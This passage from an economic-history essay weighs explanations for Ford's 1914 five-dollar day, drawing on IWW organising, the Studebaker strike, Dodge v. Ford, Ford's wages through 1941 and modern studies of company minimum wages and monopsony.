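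That spring the union sent organisers to Detroit, including Matilda Rabinowitz. Industrial Worker's *Nine Arrested in Detroit* (1913) reports that a judge fined her five dollars for obstructing traffic after she held a street meeting in front of the Ford works at Highland Park. Ford's managers stopped letting the men take their lunch outside, where the speakers were waiting.

*The Automobile Industry and the I.W.W. in Detroit* (Rabinowitz, 1913), the organiser's own account, describes nervous employers across the city. At one of the largest factories, the men gave up their lunchtime handball to wait for the speakers. Another factory threatened to cut the lunch break to thirty minutes. Employers dismissed men for talking about the union and sent so many spies to its hall that the chairman stopped reading out new members' names and used numbers instead. Rabinowitz was writing in the union's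 newspaper to encourage its supporters, and her claim that scores of men joined at every meeting is hard to reconcile with the total of about 200 Detroit members given in WKAR's *Detroit's First Auto Strike & Labor Roots* (2026).

The organisers then concentrated on Studebaker, where they already had supporters. *A Short Strike in the Automobile Industry* (Rabinowitz, 1913) explains how the strike there began. The company announced that it would pay the men a day late instead of a day early when payday fell on a Sunday or holiday. Two thousand men signed a petition for weekly pay, and the company dismissed the committee that delivered it. On 17 June a thousand men walked out in protest, and about 5,000 more followed from two other plants the same day.

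ClickOnDetroit's *How Detroit's first auto strike failed but ultimately changed things* (2026) reports that the strikers also wanted an eight-hour day and better conditions. They marched from factory to factory to bring out other car workers. On 19 June police with clubs, some on horseback, charged the marchers outside the Packard plant, and the city then banned large marches. The men returned to work after about a week. Studebaker had offered to let them draw 70 per cent of their pay each week if they applied. Roe writes that the strike also brought shorter hours, but Rabinowitz, who had good reason to publicize a victory, doesn't mention this.

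Employers could have drawn two lessons from the Studebaker strike. The first was that a union's membership was a poor guide to how many workers might strike, since a union with 200 members had helped to start a stoppage by some 6,000 men over a dispute about paydays. The second was that a large strike could be ended quickly without conceding much, as Studebaker and the police had done within days.

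Rabinowitz wrote that the men knew a summer strike was hopeless, because car factories were slack from May to September and could easily afford to lock them out. They intended to wait for the busy season. This may have been an organiser's way of describing a defeat as a postponement. Still, a manager who took the threat seriously would have expected the next strike in the winter or spring of 1914, and Ford announced its plan on 5 January.

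The organisers had also been demanding the eight-hour day. It had been the main topic at the strikers' meetings, and Ford gave it to its men half a year later. Ford had a production reason too, since two nine-hour shifts used the machinery for eighteen hours a day, while three eight-hour shifts could use it for twenty-four.

### A strike that never came

Nobody seems to have been preparing a strike at Ford in January 1914. The Studebaker and Paterson strikes had failed, and Roe reports Taylor's argument that the Wobblies were already in decline when Ford raised pay. Jobs were becoming scarce around Detroit, and men are less willing to strike when others are waiting to replace them. Ford's turnover had also made the plant difficult to organise. If union recruits had left at the same rate as everyone else in March 1913, an organiser would have lost half of them within a month.

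Defenders of the threat account reply that the company may have paid its men enough to prevent a strike. The reply is sound, but it also means that the absence of strikes cannot support the account. Evidence for it has to come from what managers said and did before they knew the outcome.

There is a little evidence of this kind. Roe takes from Nevins, the company's authorised historian, an associate's recollection that Henry Ford said he would "lick the I. W. W." by paying five dollars a day. Raff may be using the same testimony, so it should not count twice, and both had it second-hand. A contemporary interview, published in the *New York Times* in the week after the announcement, is better evidence. In it, Ford said that the unions had never managed to organise his factory and that "We pay better than anybody else." He evidently connected the two, though this does not prove that he had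 raised pay to keep unions out.

The American Federation of Labor, the craft unions' national body, tried to organise Ford's workers later in 1914 and attributed its failure to the five-dollar day. That explanation is plausible, although organisers who have failed may prefer to blame the employer's high pay.

Even a real fear of strikes can hardly explain the size of the raise. A forecast profit of $20 million comes to about $67,000 for each of 300 working days. A stoppage as long as Studebaker's would have cost Ford around $400,000 in profit, plus the salaries and upkeep it still had to pay. Ford could not easily have made up the lost cars later, because it already could not meet demand. But strikes would have had to last 150 days in a single year to cost it $10 million in profit. Studebaker had also shown that dismissals and police could defeat a strike more cheaply than a raise.

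A slowdown could plausibly have cost Ford that much. At a profit of about $170 a car, losing a quarter of a year's output would have cost the company more than $10 million. Even a smaller loss of output would have been enough, because Ford would still have been paying the men's wages. A slowdown would also have been harder for police to stop than a gathering in the street, because they could not make thousands of men work at full speed.

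The best evidence that workers like Ford's could restrict output is Stanley Mathewson's 1931 study of workers who had no union. Raff and Summers point out that some passages deal explicitly with assembly lines. Mathewson was writing about a later period, so his study shows only that a slowdown was possible. By Ford's own figures, some departments produced far more per hour after the raise, as you would expect if the men had been holding back before it, but better equipment could have had the same effect.

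The foreman William Klann remembered what also looks like an exchange between the company and its workforce as a whole. The managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, and they got some of the extra work by speeding up the lines. No one negotiated these terms, and a man who disliked them could only leave. But if the men had responded together by working slowly, the company would have gained little from faster lines, so it had good reason to offer a wage that nearly all of them would accept.

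### What the company asked for in return

If workers had forced the plan on Ford, it probably would not have included inspections of their homes. The strikers at Studebaker had not asked for an employer's advice on saving money or keeping a clean house. The historian Stephen Meyer centres his explanation on these conditions.

Meyer saw the plan as an attempt to change how workers thought and behaved, many of them recent immigrants used to different ways of working and living. The company believed that industrial efficiency depended on an American style of home life, so it made half of the five dollars depend on how a man lived as well as how he worked. English classes served the same purpose. Raff and Summers describe lessons about American homes and government, industrial efficiency and labour relations. The company also helped men to become citizens and encouraged them to vote.

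This explains features of the plan that the bargaining formula leaves out. In the formula a worker receives $w$. At Ford he received five dollars but gave up some of his privacy and his freedom to spend his own money, so his net gain was less than the raise of $2.66 a day. The company could also withhold half of a man's pay without dismissing him, which gave him a strong reason to stay out of trouble. Meyer's account is compatible with a collective threat, because an employer worried about what its men might do together would want to influence each of them separately.

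The emphasis on control also has a weakness, because the conditions show what Ford wanted in return for the money but not that it had to pay so much to get it. The conditional part of the pay, two and a half dollars a day, was more than an entire day's wage elsewhere, and many men would have put up with an inspector for much less. Meyer himself judges the programme unique, short-lived and unsuccessful.

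### Opinion before and after the announcement

If outside opinion forced Ford to raise pay, someone should have been criticising its wages before January 1914, and the organisers certainly were. Rabinowitz quoted a state estimate that the average wage in Detroit was about $2 a day, and described a city of overcrowded rooming houses and high rents. But she also complained that the newspapers supported the employers and presented Detroit as a model city. There is little sign of a wider campaign against Ford's wages in particular.

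Other employers, whose disapproval Adam Smith had thought so effective, opposed the raise. Garet Garrett, a *New York Times* reporter, found Detroit's manufacturers close to panic after the announcement. The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Did Henry Ford Double His Minimum Wage?* (2014) recounts their predictions that firms would leave the city, that car makers who tried to match Ford would go bankrupt, and that sudden wealth would demoralise Ford's own men. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Leonhardt's *The Economics of Henry Ford May Be Passé*, accused Ford of bringing "Biblical or spiritual principles" into a field where they did not belong.

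*Henry Ford "and a Car in Every Garage"* (Meier, 1994) describes newspapers' approval of Ford's plan as nearly unanimous, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the exception. *Time* recalled that people had called Ford both an "inspired millionaire" and a dangerous socialist. Some rivals suspected that he meant to drive them out of business by raising their labour costs. Other critics expected him to pacify his workers and then demand more work from them, which was close to what happened.

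The praise came after Ford decided on the raise, so it could have caused the decision only if Ford expected and wanted it. It may have made the plan hard to withdraw, since cutting the pay of such a celebrated workforce would have been embarrassing.

How the company released the news is ambiguous evidence on that point. It invited only Detroit's three daily papers, although Reuters and the national wire services had correspondents in the city. Raff and Summers infer from this that fame was not the main purpose. Raff later concluded that the company was addressing its own factory workers, which supports his theory. Both inferences seem too strong. Three local dailies would also reach workers at every other Detroit factory, and a notice on the wall would have been enough for Ford's own men. Managers must also have known that a story announcing the "greatest revolution" in workers' rewards would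 spread beyond Detroit. By the next morning, according to Time, Ford was the most-discussed man in the world, and within a week the New York papers had given him more than fifty columns.

### Fairness as a motive

Henry Ford explained the raise in terms of fairness from the start, saying that his workers deserved a share of the profits. He told the *New York Times* that he wanted 20,000 to 30,000 people to be "contented and well fed". In the same week he told reporters at the New York motor show, "I do not believe in charity." These statements do not necessarily conflict, because a man who thinks his workers have earned a share of the profits would not call paying it charity.

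Ford also gave business reasons. Garrett recalled asking him why he had raised pay when other manufacturers were trying to cut it. Ford answered that a floor sweeper whose heart was in his job could save the company five dollars a day by picking up small tools instead of sweeping them out. But Garrett published this in 1952, nearly forty years later, and a businessman might give such an answer after a generous decision has turned out well.

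Percival Perry based pay in Manchester on what a family needed, and Ford could have learned from his experience that a fair wage might also be profitable. This example does less to explain the timing of the five-dollar day, because Ford had heard about it in 1912 and did nothing comparable for more than a year. The lesson later became something of a formula inside the company. When Perry asked to cut wages at Manchester in 1928, he began by assuring the head office that high wages were "a sound investment on our part".

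The Saturday Evening Post also retells a story about how the company arrived at five dollars. Ford wrote the old minimum on a blackboard and told his managers to work out how much more they could give the men. They raised the figure in small steps through the day, while he kept coming in to say "Not enough." When they reached $4.80, one of them asked sarcastically why he did not make it five and bust the company right. Ford agreed to five. The story comes from a 1953 article that the company sponsored, so it may well have been embellished. If it is roughly true, nobody had calculated the wage that would maximise profit or the lowest one that would keep the Wobblies out.

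Ford could make this kind of decision because he owned 58.5 per cent of the stock and could outvote everyone else. His stake also meant that he bore almost $6 million of the plan's expected cost himself. The company had very little competition in cheap cars, whereas a manufacturer with close rivals and thin profits could not have kept paying double on principle for long. Roe argues more generally that companies can respond to pressure from workers or the public more easily when they have large rents to share.

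### Why the other shareholders kept quiet

The minority shareholders were paying about $4 million of the cost, but none seems to have objected seriously in 1914. In November 1916, two of them, the brothers John and Horace Dodge, sued the company. Figures in the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) help explain the change.

The company paid shareholders a special dividend of $10 million on 16 June 1913, the day before the Studebaker strike began. In 1914, the first year of the five-dollar day, it paid five special dividends totaling $11 million, on top of the regular $1.2 million. Shareholders received slightly more cash than in 1913. The Dodges owned a tenth of the stock, so they got $1.1 million of that year's special dividends. They may have stayed silent because they thought higher pay was good business, or because they had little to complain about. John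 Dodge had left the board in August 1913 and would have had no vote on the plan.

Ford Motor Company made a profit of $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held more than $50 million in cash, but it had paid no special dividend since October 1915. Henry Ford wanted to spend the money on new factories, including a huge plant on the River Rouge, and to cut the price of the car from $440 to $360. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of his system to as many people as possible.

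The Dodges asked the court to stop the expansion and order the company to distribute most of its cash. They did not ask for lower wages, although more than 36,000 employees by then earned at least five dollars a day. They estimated that the price cut alone would cost the company at least $40 million a year, four times the original budget for the five-dollar day. The lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that the shareholders had resented the raise.

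The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". It let the company build the River Rouge plant but upheld an order to pay a large dividend. *Kales v. Woodworth* (1927), a later tax case in the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the amount as half of the cash surplus the company held at the end of July 1916.

Ford could have defended himself by arguing that good pay and expansion were the best way to make money. Roe suggests that Ford avoided this argument because it would have hurt the business. Workers and customers who admired his generosity might have felt differently if he had testified that he was paying to keep unions out and protect a near-monopoly. This is possible, and it is a reason not to take his talk of doing good at face value. But if we treat his talk of profit as evidence that he wanted profit, and his talk of generosity as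 evidence that he was hiding that motive, nothing he said could count against the theory.

The dividends are more informative than the testimony. In 1914 Ford made enough money to pay its workers about twice the going rate and its shareholders more than the year before, so whatever mix of fear and fairness motivated the raise, the company did not yet have to choose between workers and shareholders.

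## Ford's wages from 1914 to 1941 as a longer test

The five-dollar day is hard to explain partly because so much else changed at the same time. But Ford kept setting a minimum wage through a wartime boom, two slumps and the arrival of a union, and a good explanation of the 1914 raise should also help explain those later wages.

The table converts the minimum into 1914 prices using the yearly index in the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913*. The annual turnover figures that Raff and Summers reprint stop in 1915.

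| Date | Minimum daily pay | In 1914 prices | Labour turnover in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1913 | $2.34 | $2.36 | 370% |
| 1914 | $5 | $5.00 | 54% |
| 1915 | $5 | $4.95 | 16% |
| 1916 | $5 | $4.59 | |
| 1918 | $5 | $3.33 | |
| 1919 | $6 | $3.47 | |
| 1920 | $6 | $3.00 | |
| 1922 | $6 | $3.57 | |
| 1928 | $6 | $3.49 | |
| 1930 | $7 | $4.19 | |
| November 1931 | $6 | $3.95 | |
| 1932 | $4 | $2.94 | |
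| March 1934 | $5 | $3.73 | |
| May 1935 | $6 | $4.38 | |
| June 1941 | Highest rates in the industry | | |

None of the later minimums in the table bought as much as the original five dollars. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) states that inflation during the First World War halved the wage's purchasing power, but the index shows a loss of a third by 1918. By 1920 five dollars had lost half its value and the minimum had risen to six dollars, which bought only 27 per cent more than the minimum in late 1913.

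Daily rates also don't reflect the shorter working week. Ford's factories moved from six days to five in 1926, a change that *Ford factory workers get 40-hour week* traces to a decision made in 1922. At the minimum of six dollars a day, a full week then paid $30 instead of $36. In 1932 a full week at the minimum paid $20, or $14.71 in 1914 prices. That was hardly more than the $14.18 a man could earn in a week in late 1913, although he now worked 40 hours instead of 54.

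The explanations lead to different expectations for these years:

| Episode | Competition for workers | Efficiency wages | Bargaining and social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| War boom, 1915–18 | Rivals raise pay, and Ford follows once it starts to lose men | Ford raises pay along with its rivals, so that its jobs stay better than theirs | Ford raises pay, because high profits and scarce labour strengthen its workers |
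| Six-dollar day, 1919 | A raise that catches up with the market | A raise that puts Ford well ahead again | A raise in response to unrest or criticism |
| Slump, 1920–21 | A cut | A cut, or harder work for the same pay | A cut, unless opinion prevents it |
| Seven-dollar day, 1929 | No raise | No raise | A raise only if politicians or the public press for one |
| Cuts, 1931–32 | A cut | A cut | A cut, perhaps delayed by public promises |
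| Union contract, 1941 | Pay rises with defence orders, whether or not there is a union | Little change, since Ford already pays what is most profitable | Better terms after a strike |

### The war boom and the six-dollar day

Ford kept its minimum at five dollars a day for five years while other employers caught up. Raff thought the raises that came to Detroit's car industry with the war orders had nothing to do with Ford's example. No continuous record of rivals' pay shows exactly how far Ford's lead shrank, but it must have shrunk a good deal if their pay was rising and Ford's minimum was not.

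The six-dollar day took effect at the start of 1919. According to a newspaper report reprinted in *1919 Minimum Wage* (2011), about 28,000 employees got another dollar a day, while 23,000, or 45 per cent of the workforce, already earned six dollars or more. The new minimum was only 20 per cent higher than the old one, though consumer prices had risen by half since 1914. This looks like an employer catching up with the market, as the competitive account predicts.

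Defenders of the efficiency-wage account could reply that the minimum is a poor guide to what Ford paid, because the company might have kept its wage lead by moving men up its pay scale. Some of the 23,000 may have gained this way, but others were presumably skilled men who would have earned more than the minimum anyway.

Model T prices give little support to Henry Ford's claim that the six-dollar wage was cheaper than the five-dollar one. Raff and Summers list the car at $360 in 1917, $450 in 1918 and $525 in 1919. Adjusted for general inflation, the price rose 14 per cent over those two years, after falling every year since 1910. More expensive materials could explain the increase even if labour was becoming more productive, but buyers did not see the savings in the price.

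If pay alone had kept men at Ford, many should have started leaving again as Ford's wage lead shrank. The best evidence comes from Ford's personnel files, from which Foote and colleagues sampled the histories of more than 4,000 people who joined in or after 1918 and left by 1947. In an average month, the white workers in their main sample had been at Ford for an average of about 26 months and the black workers for about 29. If every job had changed hands at the 1913 rate, the average would have been about three months.

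Turnover therefore seems to have stayed well below its 1913 level over the period. These averages could still hide a wave of departures in 1919 or 1920, or high turnover in a minority of jobs. Low turnover in the 1920s would also be weak evidence about Ford in particular, because Owen's *Worker Turnover in the 1920s* describes a decline across American manufacturing that changes in labour supply do not explain well.

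### Whether other car makers followed

In the week Ford announced the five-dollar day in 1914, the *Detroit News* reported that other car makers did not expect it to affect them. The treasurer of one firm said that "the Ford plant can only give employment to so many men" and that everyone else would have to work elsewhere at the prevailing wage. Raff and Summers, who quote him, add that the company historian Allan Nevins thought the plan had helped the other firms. Men came to Detroit hoping for five dollars a day, and Ford's rivals could hire those it turned away. A large employer's raise can therefore make it easier for nearby firms to hire without raising pay, at least for a time.

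Later accounts tend to describe more imitation than this. Ford's *No One Loses Anything* (2024) states that competitors and suppliers adopted the company's high-wage philosophy, and The Saturday Evening Post writes that every other car company "eventually" adopted its standard for wages, which could mean years later. Raff and Summers cite the historian John Rae's finding that by 1928 car workers earned almost 40 per cent more than workers in the rest of manufacturing. The United Automobile Workers (UAW) was not yet an important force in the industry, so union contracts cannot explain the difference.

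Rae thought that other firms adopted high wages as they adopted Ford's technology. Raff (1995) explains in *The Puzzling Profusion of Compensation Systems in the Interwar Automobile Industry* that this happened slowly. When Ford announced the five-dollar day, it was the only car maker that paid all its workers by time. Most others paid by the piece. Piece rates made sense while small groups of men assembled cars separately, because anyone who worked faster produced more for the firm. On an assembly line, a fast worker's extra parts pile up in front of the next man. Ford wanted everyone to keep to one pace, so it paid by time and dismissed men who fell behind.

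Other firms kept the older methods of payment for years. In a government survey of 99 plants about a decade later, nearly 40 per cent had some kind of bonus scheme. Studebaker rearranged its factory in 1913 so that the work moved to the men, but between then and 1916 it still bought general-purpose machine tools rather than the specialised ones Ford used. Its machinery was less expensive to leave idle, so it had less reason to pay Ford's wages. This pattern fits an efficiency wage or a payment to prevent disruption. It also fits competition for workers, if the new machines increased the marginal product of labour and firms then bid against one another for men.

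Studebaker's experience also shows that a large jump in output per hour did not require double pay, which bears on how much of Ford's productivity gain came from the raise. Raff found that Studebaker's new layout alone cut the hours of work in each car by about 47 per cent. That is 89 per cent more output per hour, close to the highest estimate for Ford after January 1914, and Studebaker achieved it without a five-dollar day. Ford had already made many of the same changes before the raise, so it probably had less to gain from them afterwards.

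The 40 per cent difference in 1928 may also overstate how much better off car workers were. *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's study of race in the United States, points out that daily rates in the industry were high but the work was insecure and seasonal. If the difference was in daily pay, a car worker with 37 weeks of work would have earned about as much in a year as another factory worker with 52. Part of the difference probably compensated workers for lay-offs.

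### Harder work after the slump of 1920

Prices fell by 16 per cent between 1920 and 1922, but Ford kept its minimum wage at six dollars a day, so that wage bought 19 per cent more. The company responded to the slump by laying off workers, 70,000 of them in 1920 according to the World Socialist Web Site. That is more than the 51,000 people Ford had employed at the start of 1919, so the workforce must have grown a great deal in between, or the figure must include men whom Ford soon took back.

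The company also changed what it demanded for the money. Foote and colleagues write that after 1921 it began speeding up the work and keeping workers constantly insecure. It stopped men from talking to one another unless their jobs required it. A worker from the 1920s described the production rule as "if you can't get it out, you get out."

Efficiency-wage theory explains this combination better than the competitive account, in which a slump should lower pay. In the Shapiro and Stiglitz model, an employer can respond to a slump by demanding harder work instead of paying less, as Ford seems to have done. In the earlier example, a wage of $2.10 was just enough to make a man do work he would want 50 cents a day to put up with. If a slump lengthens the search for a new job from twenty days to a hundred, the same wage is enough to make him do work he would want 79 cents a day to put up with.

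Ford returned to harsher supervision after its wage lead had shrunk, but the timing suggests more than one cause. If the company had tightened discipline because its wage no longer stood out, it should have done so by 1919, when jobs were plentiful. Instead, it did so after a slump, when workers were least able to object. That also fits the bargaining account, since an employer has less reason to treat its workers well when it has little to fear from them.

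The regime continued after the slump. Weber State University's *A Job at Ford's* describes faster lines and a private police force that spied on employees. The company had once used extra pay and home visits to discourage trouble, but by the late 1920s it relied much more on surveillance and the fear of dismissal.

### The seven-dollar day and the cuts

Ford raised its minimum wage from six dollars a day to seven in early December 1929, just after the stock market crash in October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wage Cuts, Once Unthinkable, May Become a Common Cost-Cutting Tool*, Henry Ford met President Hoover and then told reporters he would raise wages to help his workers through the economic "dislocation". Ford's own history page wrongly dates the seven-dollar wage to before the Depression.

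Ford did not need to do this to compete for workers. Jobs were about to become very scarce, so the company did not need a larger premium to keep its men or make them work, and it had no union to satisfy. Social pressure, reinforced by Henry Ford's belief that high wages create customers, is the most plausible of the four explanations. He made the promise in public, straight after seeing a president, when the normal response to a downturn would have been to cut pay. This shows that Ford would sometimes raise pay when he had no labour-market reason to, though it does not prove that similar motives produced the five-dollar day.

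The higher rate helped only those who kept their jobs. Rise Up Detroit's *Great Depression* describes Ford laying off workers while proposing raises and promising not to cut wages. Falling prices raised the value of the seven-dollar minimum to $4.61 in 1914 prices by 1931, the closest the minimum came to its original value. The Rotorua Morning Post's *Wage Cuts* (1931) reported from Detroit that the company went back to six dollars at the end of October that year, and by 1932 the minimum was four dollars.

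All the explanations predict wage cuts in a depression this deep, so the cuts do little to show which is right. The workers' behaviour is more informative. Foote and colleagues compared men who joined Ford between 1918 and 1929 with men who joined between 1930 and 1940. Most groups quit less often in the second period, although pay had fallen for part of it. They judged Ford's pay against their other options, which had become much worse. White men in the foundry, where the work was hot and dangerous, were the exception and kept leaving quickly.

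The unemployed put pressure on the company too. On 7 March 1932, between 3,000 and 5,000 people marched from Detroit to Ford's River Rouge plant. Their demands, listed in the Reuther Library's *Ford Hunger March*, included the right to organise as well as relief and medical care for laid-off Ford workers. Some marchers died in a battle at the gates. The company did not raise pay in response, and two years later the minimum was still four dollars.

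Ford then restored the old rates in steps. In February 1934 it raised the pay of 20,000 production workers by 10 per cent, and Henry Ford told reporters that he wanted to return to six dollars as soon as possible, according to the Evening Star's *Ford Motor Works* (1934). The next month it set a minimum of five dollars, which the Otago Daily Times' *Ford Employees* (1934) said would affect 47,000 of Ford's 100,000 employees. Ford restored the six-dollar minimum in May 1935. The New Zealand Herald's *Increased Wages* (1935) put the cost at $2 million a month, enough to pay about 92,000 people an extra dollar a day for a five-day week, so nearly everyone must have received a raise, including those already above the minimum.

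Business was recovering by then, which under any of the theories could explain why Ford restored wages. Workers were also organising again, and in July 1935 Congress passed a law protecting their right to do so. Ford may have raised wages partly to keep the UAW out, but the raises came too close to the general recovery for us to tell.

### The union contract of 1941

Ford was the last of the three big car makers to accept a union. *Ford-UAW Contract* notes that General Motors, Chrysler and others already had contracts. Ford did far more to punish organisers in the 1930s than in 1914, which kept the union out for several years after Ford's main rivals had accepted it.

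In April 1941 Harry Bennett, who ran Ford's Service Department, fired eight union members. The UAW describes the strike that followed as a ten-day impasse, with pickets blocking replacement workers. Henry Ford had threatened to close his plants rather than sign a contract, but on 20 June the company signed one. *Ford signs first contract with autoworkers union* reports that the company agreed to match the highest wage rates in the industry, deduct union dues from pay, and pay back wages to more than 4,000 workers it had wrongfully fired.

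A promise to match the industry's best rates would have cost Ford nothing in 1914, because it already paid them, but the union evidently thought the promise was worth having in 1941. Competition was probably also pushing up pay then. Foote and colleagues found that foundry work, which usually paid no more than other work at Ford, began to pay slightly more in the early 1940s, when the company was hiring quickly. But competition would not have made Ford collect the union's dues or compensate the men it had fired, and the strike is by far the best explanation for those terms.

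Ford still had some hold over its workers. About 2,500 black workers who were in the foundry when the strike began did not join it. Henry Ford had cultivated the city's black churches for years, and ministers who publicly supported his views could recommend men for jobs. These workers had the worst prospects elsewhere and so the most to lose. Their reluctance to strike suggests that a job much better than the alternatives can weaken support for a union, even when the work is unpleasant.

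### How far one employer can move a market

Black workers also provide the best evidence of how Ford's pay affected other employers. Lanning and Reynolds combined Ford's personnel records from 1918 to 1947 with the 1940 census in *The Impact of Ford Motor Company’s Voluntary Equal Wage Policy* (2022), which Lanning summarises in the Chicago Fed's *How Ford Motor’s Equal Pay Policies Reduced Overall Labor Market Discrimination* (2021). White workers in south-eastern Michigan earned an average of 28 cents an hour more than black workers, and 18 cents more within the car industry. At Ford there was almost no difference.

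To estimate what would have happened without Ford's policy, they compared Detroit with Buffalo, Chicago, Cleveland and Milwaukee, and built a search model, in which workers get job offers one at a time and decide whether to accept or keep looking. If one in five job offers to black workers comes from Ford at 75 cents an hour and the rest pay 45 cents, a worker who turns down 45 cents can expect his next offer to average 51 cents. Employers who discriminate then have to raise their offers, or more black workers will leave or refuse to join, so Ford's policy raises pay even for people who never work there.

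In the simulations, Ford's policy reduced the racial pay gap across the region by as much as 50 per cent. The gap fell by nearly 40 per cent at companies other than Ford and by up to 77 per cent among car workers. These estimates come from a model, because nobody can observe Detroit without Ford, and the largest may be too high. A 50 per cent reduction would mean that the regional gap without Ford was 56 cents, twice its actual size. If white pay were unchanged, average black pay would then have been about 22 cents an hour, below the federal minimum wage of the time, though many jobs were exempt from it.

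The data give little evidence of whether Ford paid less than other car makers by 1939. Ford workers averaged 73 cents an hour, against 88 cents for white workers in the industry as a whole, but the Ford average covers three decades, adjusted to 1939 prices, while the industry figure is for 1939 alone. If the six-dollar minimum of 1935 still applied in 1939, even the lowest-paid Ford worker on an eight-hour day earned 75 cents an hour, more than the 73-cent average.

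Ford could affect black workers' pay so much because it offered a large share of the jobs open to them. *Making the Effort* puts that share at one half, which may be too high. Foote and colleagues' figures for about 1940 suggest nearer a third, with about 11,000 black workers at Ford's Michigan plants and 33,600 employed black men living in the city. Either share is large enough for other employers to notice. In 1914 a man at another Detroit factory had much less chance of a job at Ford. Thousands were already waiting for one, and by 1916 the company was refusing to hire men away from other firms. His employer therefore didn't have to raise his pay until war orders created other jobs he could take.

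## What modern studies show about competition, profits and worker power

Every Ford worker who qualified for the five dollars got it from the same date, so economists can't compare them with similar Ford men who didn't get it. Some modern employers have raised pay in only some of their buildings, and economists can now follow millions of workers from job to job through payroll and tax records. These data help separate causes that are mixed together in the Ford records.

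### A five-dollar day in the warehouses

The nearest modern equivalent of the five-dollar day is the company-wide minimum wage of $15 an hour that a large American company introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, studied its effects in about fifty warehouses. Half already had base pay above $15, so their pay did not change. In the rest, everyone got a raise of 50 cents to $2 an hour, depending on how far base pay had been below $15. Executives set one figure for the whole company, and regional managers heard about it only days before the announcement, so the company did not choose which warehouses got raises based on how well they were doing.

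With a raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5 per cent, monthly departures fell from 8.4 per 100 workers to 4.3. Unexcused absence fell by 19 per cent, and workers moved 5.7 per cent more boxes an hour. About half of the fall in absence came from people who already worked there, so it was not only due to the company attracting more reliable recruits.

The company spent $1,950 on training and paperwork for each new worker, and the savings from lower turnover covered only 36 cents of every dollar the raise cost. Raff and Summers estimated that the figure at Ford was about 6 cents. In both cases the raise could be profitable only if the workers also produced more. Labour had cost the warehouses $3.42 a box, so the extra boxes were worth about $1.33 an hour per worker. The raise cost $1.30 an hour with taxes and benefits. Including the turnover savings, the raise was profitable if the company had more boxes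 to move or could schedule fewer hours.

The estimated gain in output is less certain than the estimated fall in departures. When Emanuel and Harrington reassigned the raises among the warehouses at random, 12 per cent of the random versions showed a gain in output at least as large as the real one, while 4 per cent showed as large a fall in departures. The pandemic may also have affected how workers responded. They also checked a single warehouse that had raised pay from $16 to $18 a few years earlier. Departures there fell from 19.6 to 11.9 per 100 workers a month, and output per hour rose by 16 per cent. But local managers had asked for that raise because turnover was so high, and unusually high turnover often falls by itself. Head office took months to approve the request, so it is less likely that turnover happened to fall by itself just as the raise took effect.

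The paper's estimates have changed between versions. Marginal Revolution's *Efficiency wages for warehouse workers* (2020) quotes an early draft that estimated $1.10 of extra output for each extra $1 of wages. SLT Creative's summary of an earlier version reports that call-centre staff handled 7 per cent more calls a day when their pay rose by $1 relative to local wages. The 2026 paper does not include the call-centre result, so it deserves little weight.

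Experience could account for about a quarter of the improvement in the warehouses, because workers stayed longer and warehouses with longer-serving staff moved more boxes. Effort seems to matter too. Emanuel and Harrington also obtained records of 310,080 warehouse placements from a staffing agency. Workers were 11 per cent more likely to get an "excellent" rating in a job that paid $1 more, and about half of that difference remained when the researchers compared the same person in different jobs.

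Gratitude alone would probably not have kept output up. Jayaraman, Ray and de Véricourt (2016), whom Emanuel and Harrington cite, found that Indian tea pickers who were hard to dismiss produced much more after a raise, but not for long. In the warehouses, the gain lasted for the year the data cover and was larger where there were many other warehouse jobs. A dismissed worker there can soon find another job, but not one that pays as well, so higher pay gives workers a reason to work hard even when they have little fear of unemployment.

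The company had not expected any of this. When its finance staff considered raises, they counted the savings from lower turnover but ignored output. A raise can therefore work as an efficiency wage even if nobody planned it as one. The same may be true of Ford's five-dollar day, since the personnel manager said the company had not estimated its effect on production.

### How readily workers leave

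In *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, Derenoncourt and Weil (2024) provide evidence on quitting from a much larger group of workers, using payroll records for about 18 million hourly workers. They studied 20 occasions between 2014 and 2023 when one of five very large retailers introduced or raised a company-wide minimum wage. A $15 minimum requires a large raise in a low-wage town and hardly any in an expensive city, so they compared places by the size of the raise required.

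The $15 minimums raised the retailers' hourly pay by about 10 per cent on average. The rate at which workers left for other companies in the data fell by about 13 per cent. Employment rose by 4.6 per cent only because more people stayed. If anything, the retailers hired fewer new workers.

The table uses the shortcut described earlier, which sets $e$, the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, at twice the quit elasticity. The table omits the minus signs.

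| Setting | Quit elasticity | $e$ | Markdown if pay does not affect output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1913–14 | 0.7 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 5.0 | 17% to 42% |
| Five large retailers, 2014–23 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 2.2 to 2.4 | about 30% |
| One warehouse before the pandemic | 3.2 | 6.4 | 13% |
| About fifty warehouses during the pandemic | 8.7 | 17.4 | 5% |

Warehouses cluster around motorway junctions, so their workers have many similar employers to choose from and, unsurprisingly, leave readily. But the estimate of 8.7 is very imprecise. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7, for which the formula gives a markdown of 23 per cent, to 15.7, for which it gives 3 per cent.

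The shortcut itself may be wrong. Datta (2023), cited by Emanuel and Harrington, found that recruitment was more sensitive to pay than departures were at a large British service company. If that is common, $e$ is higher than these figures suggest and employers have less power. The retailers' employment grew by only 0.35 to 0.45 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, but this need not mean that $e$ is low. An employer that loses fewer workers needs fewer recruits, so its headcount does not measure how many people would have taken a job there.

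A high markdown in the last column also does not mean that the employer will pay that little. Suppose that output per worker rises by $p$ per cent when pay rises by 1 per cent. In Emanuel and Harrington's model, the most profitable wage is

$$\text{wage} = \text{marginal product} \times \frac{e+p}{e+1}$$

for values of $p$ up to 1. If $p$ is 0, this is the ordinary monopsony formula. If $p$ is 1, the employer gains nothing by underpaying, however reluctant its workers are to leave. Above 1, it does better to raise pay than to hire more people, and it turns applicants away.

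In the warehouses, $p$ was about 1. For a retailer with an $e$ of 2.3, a $p$ of one half would cut the markdown from 30 per cent to 15. Even if the new machinery contributed nothing, $p$ at Ford was between a half and three quarters, so the company would still have had some reason to use its monopsony power.

### One employer's raise and its neighbours

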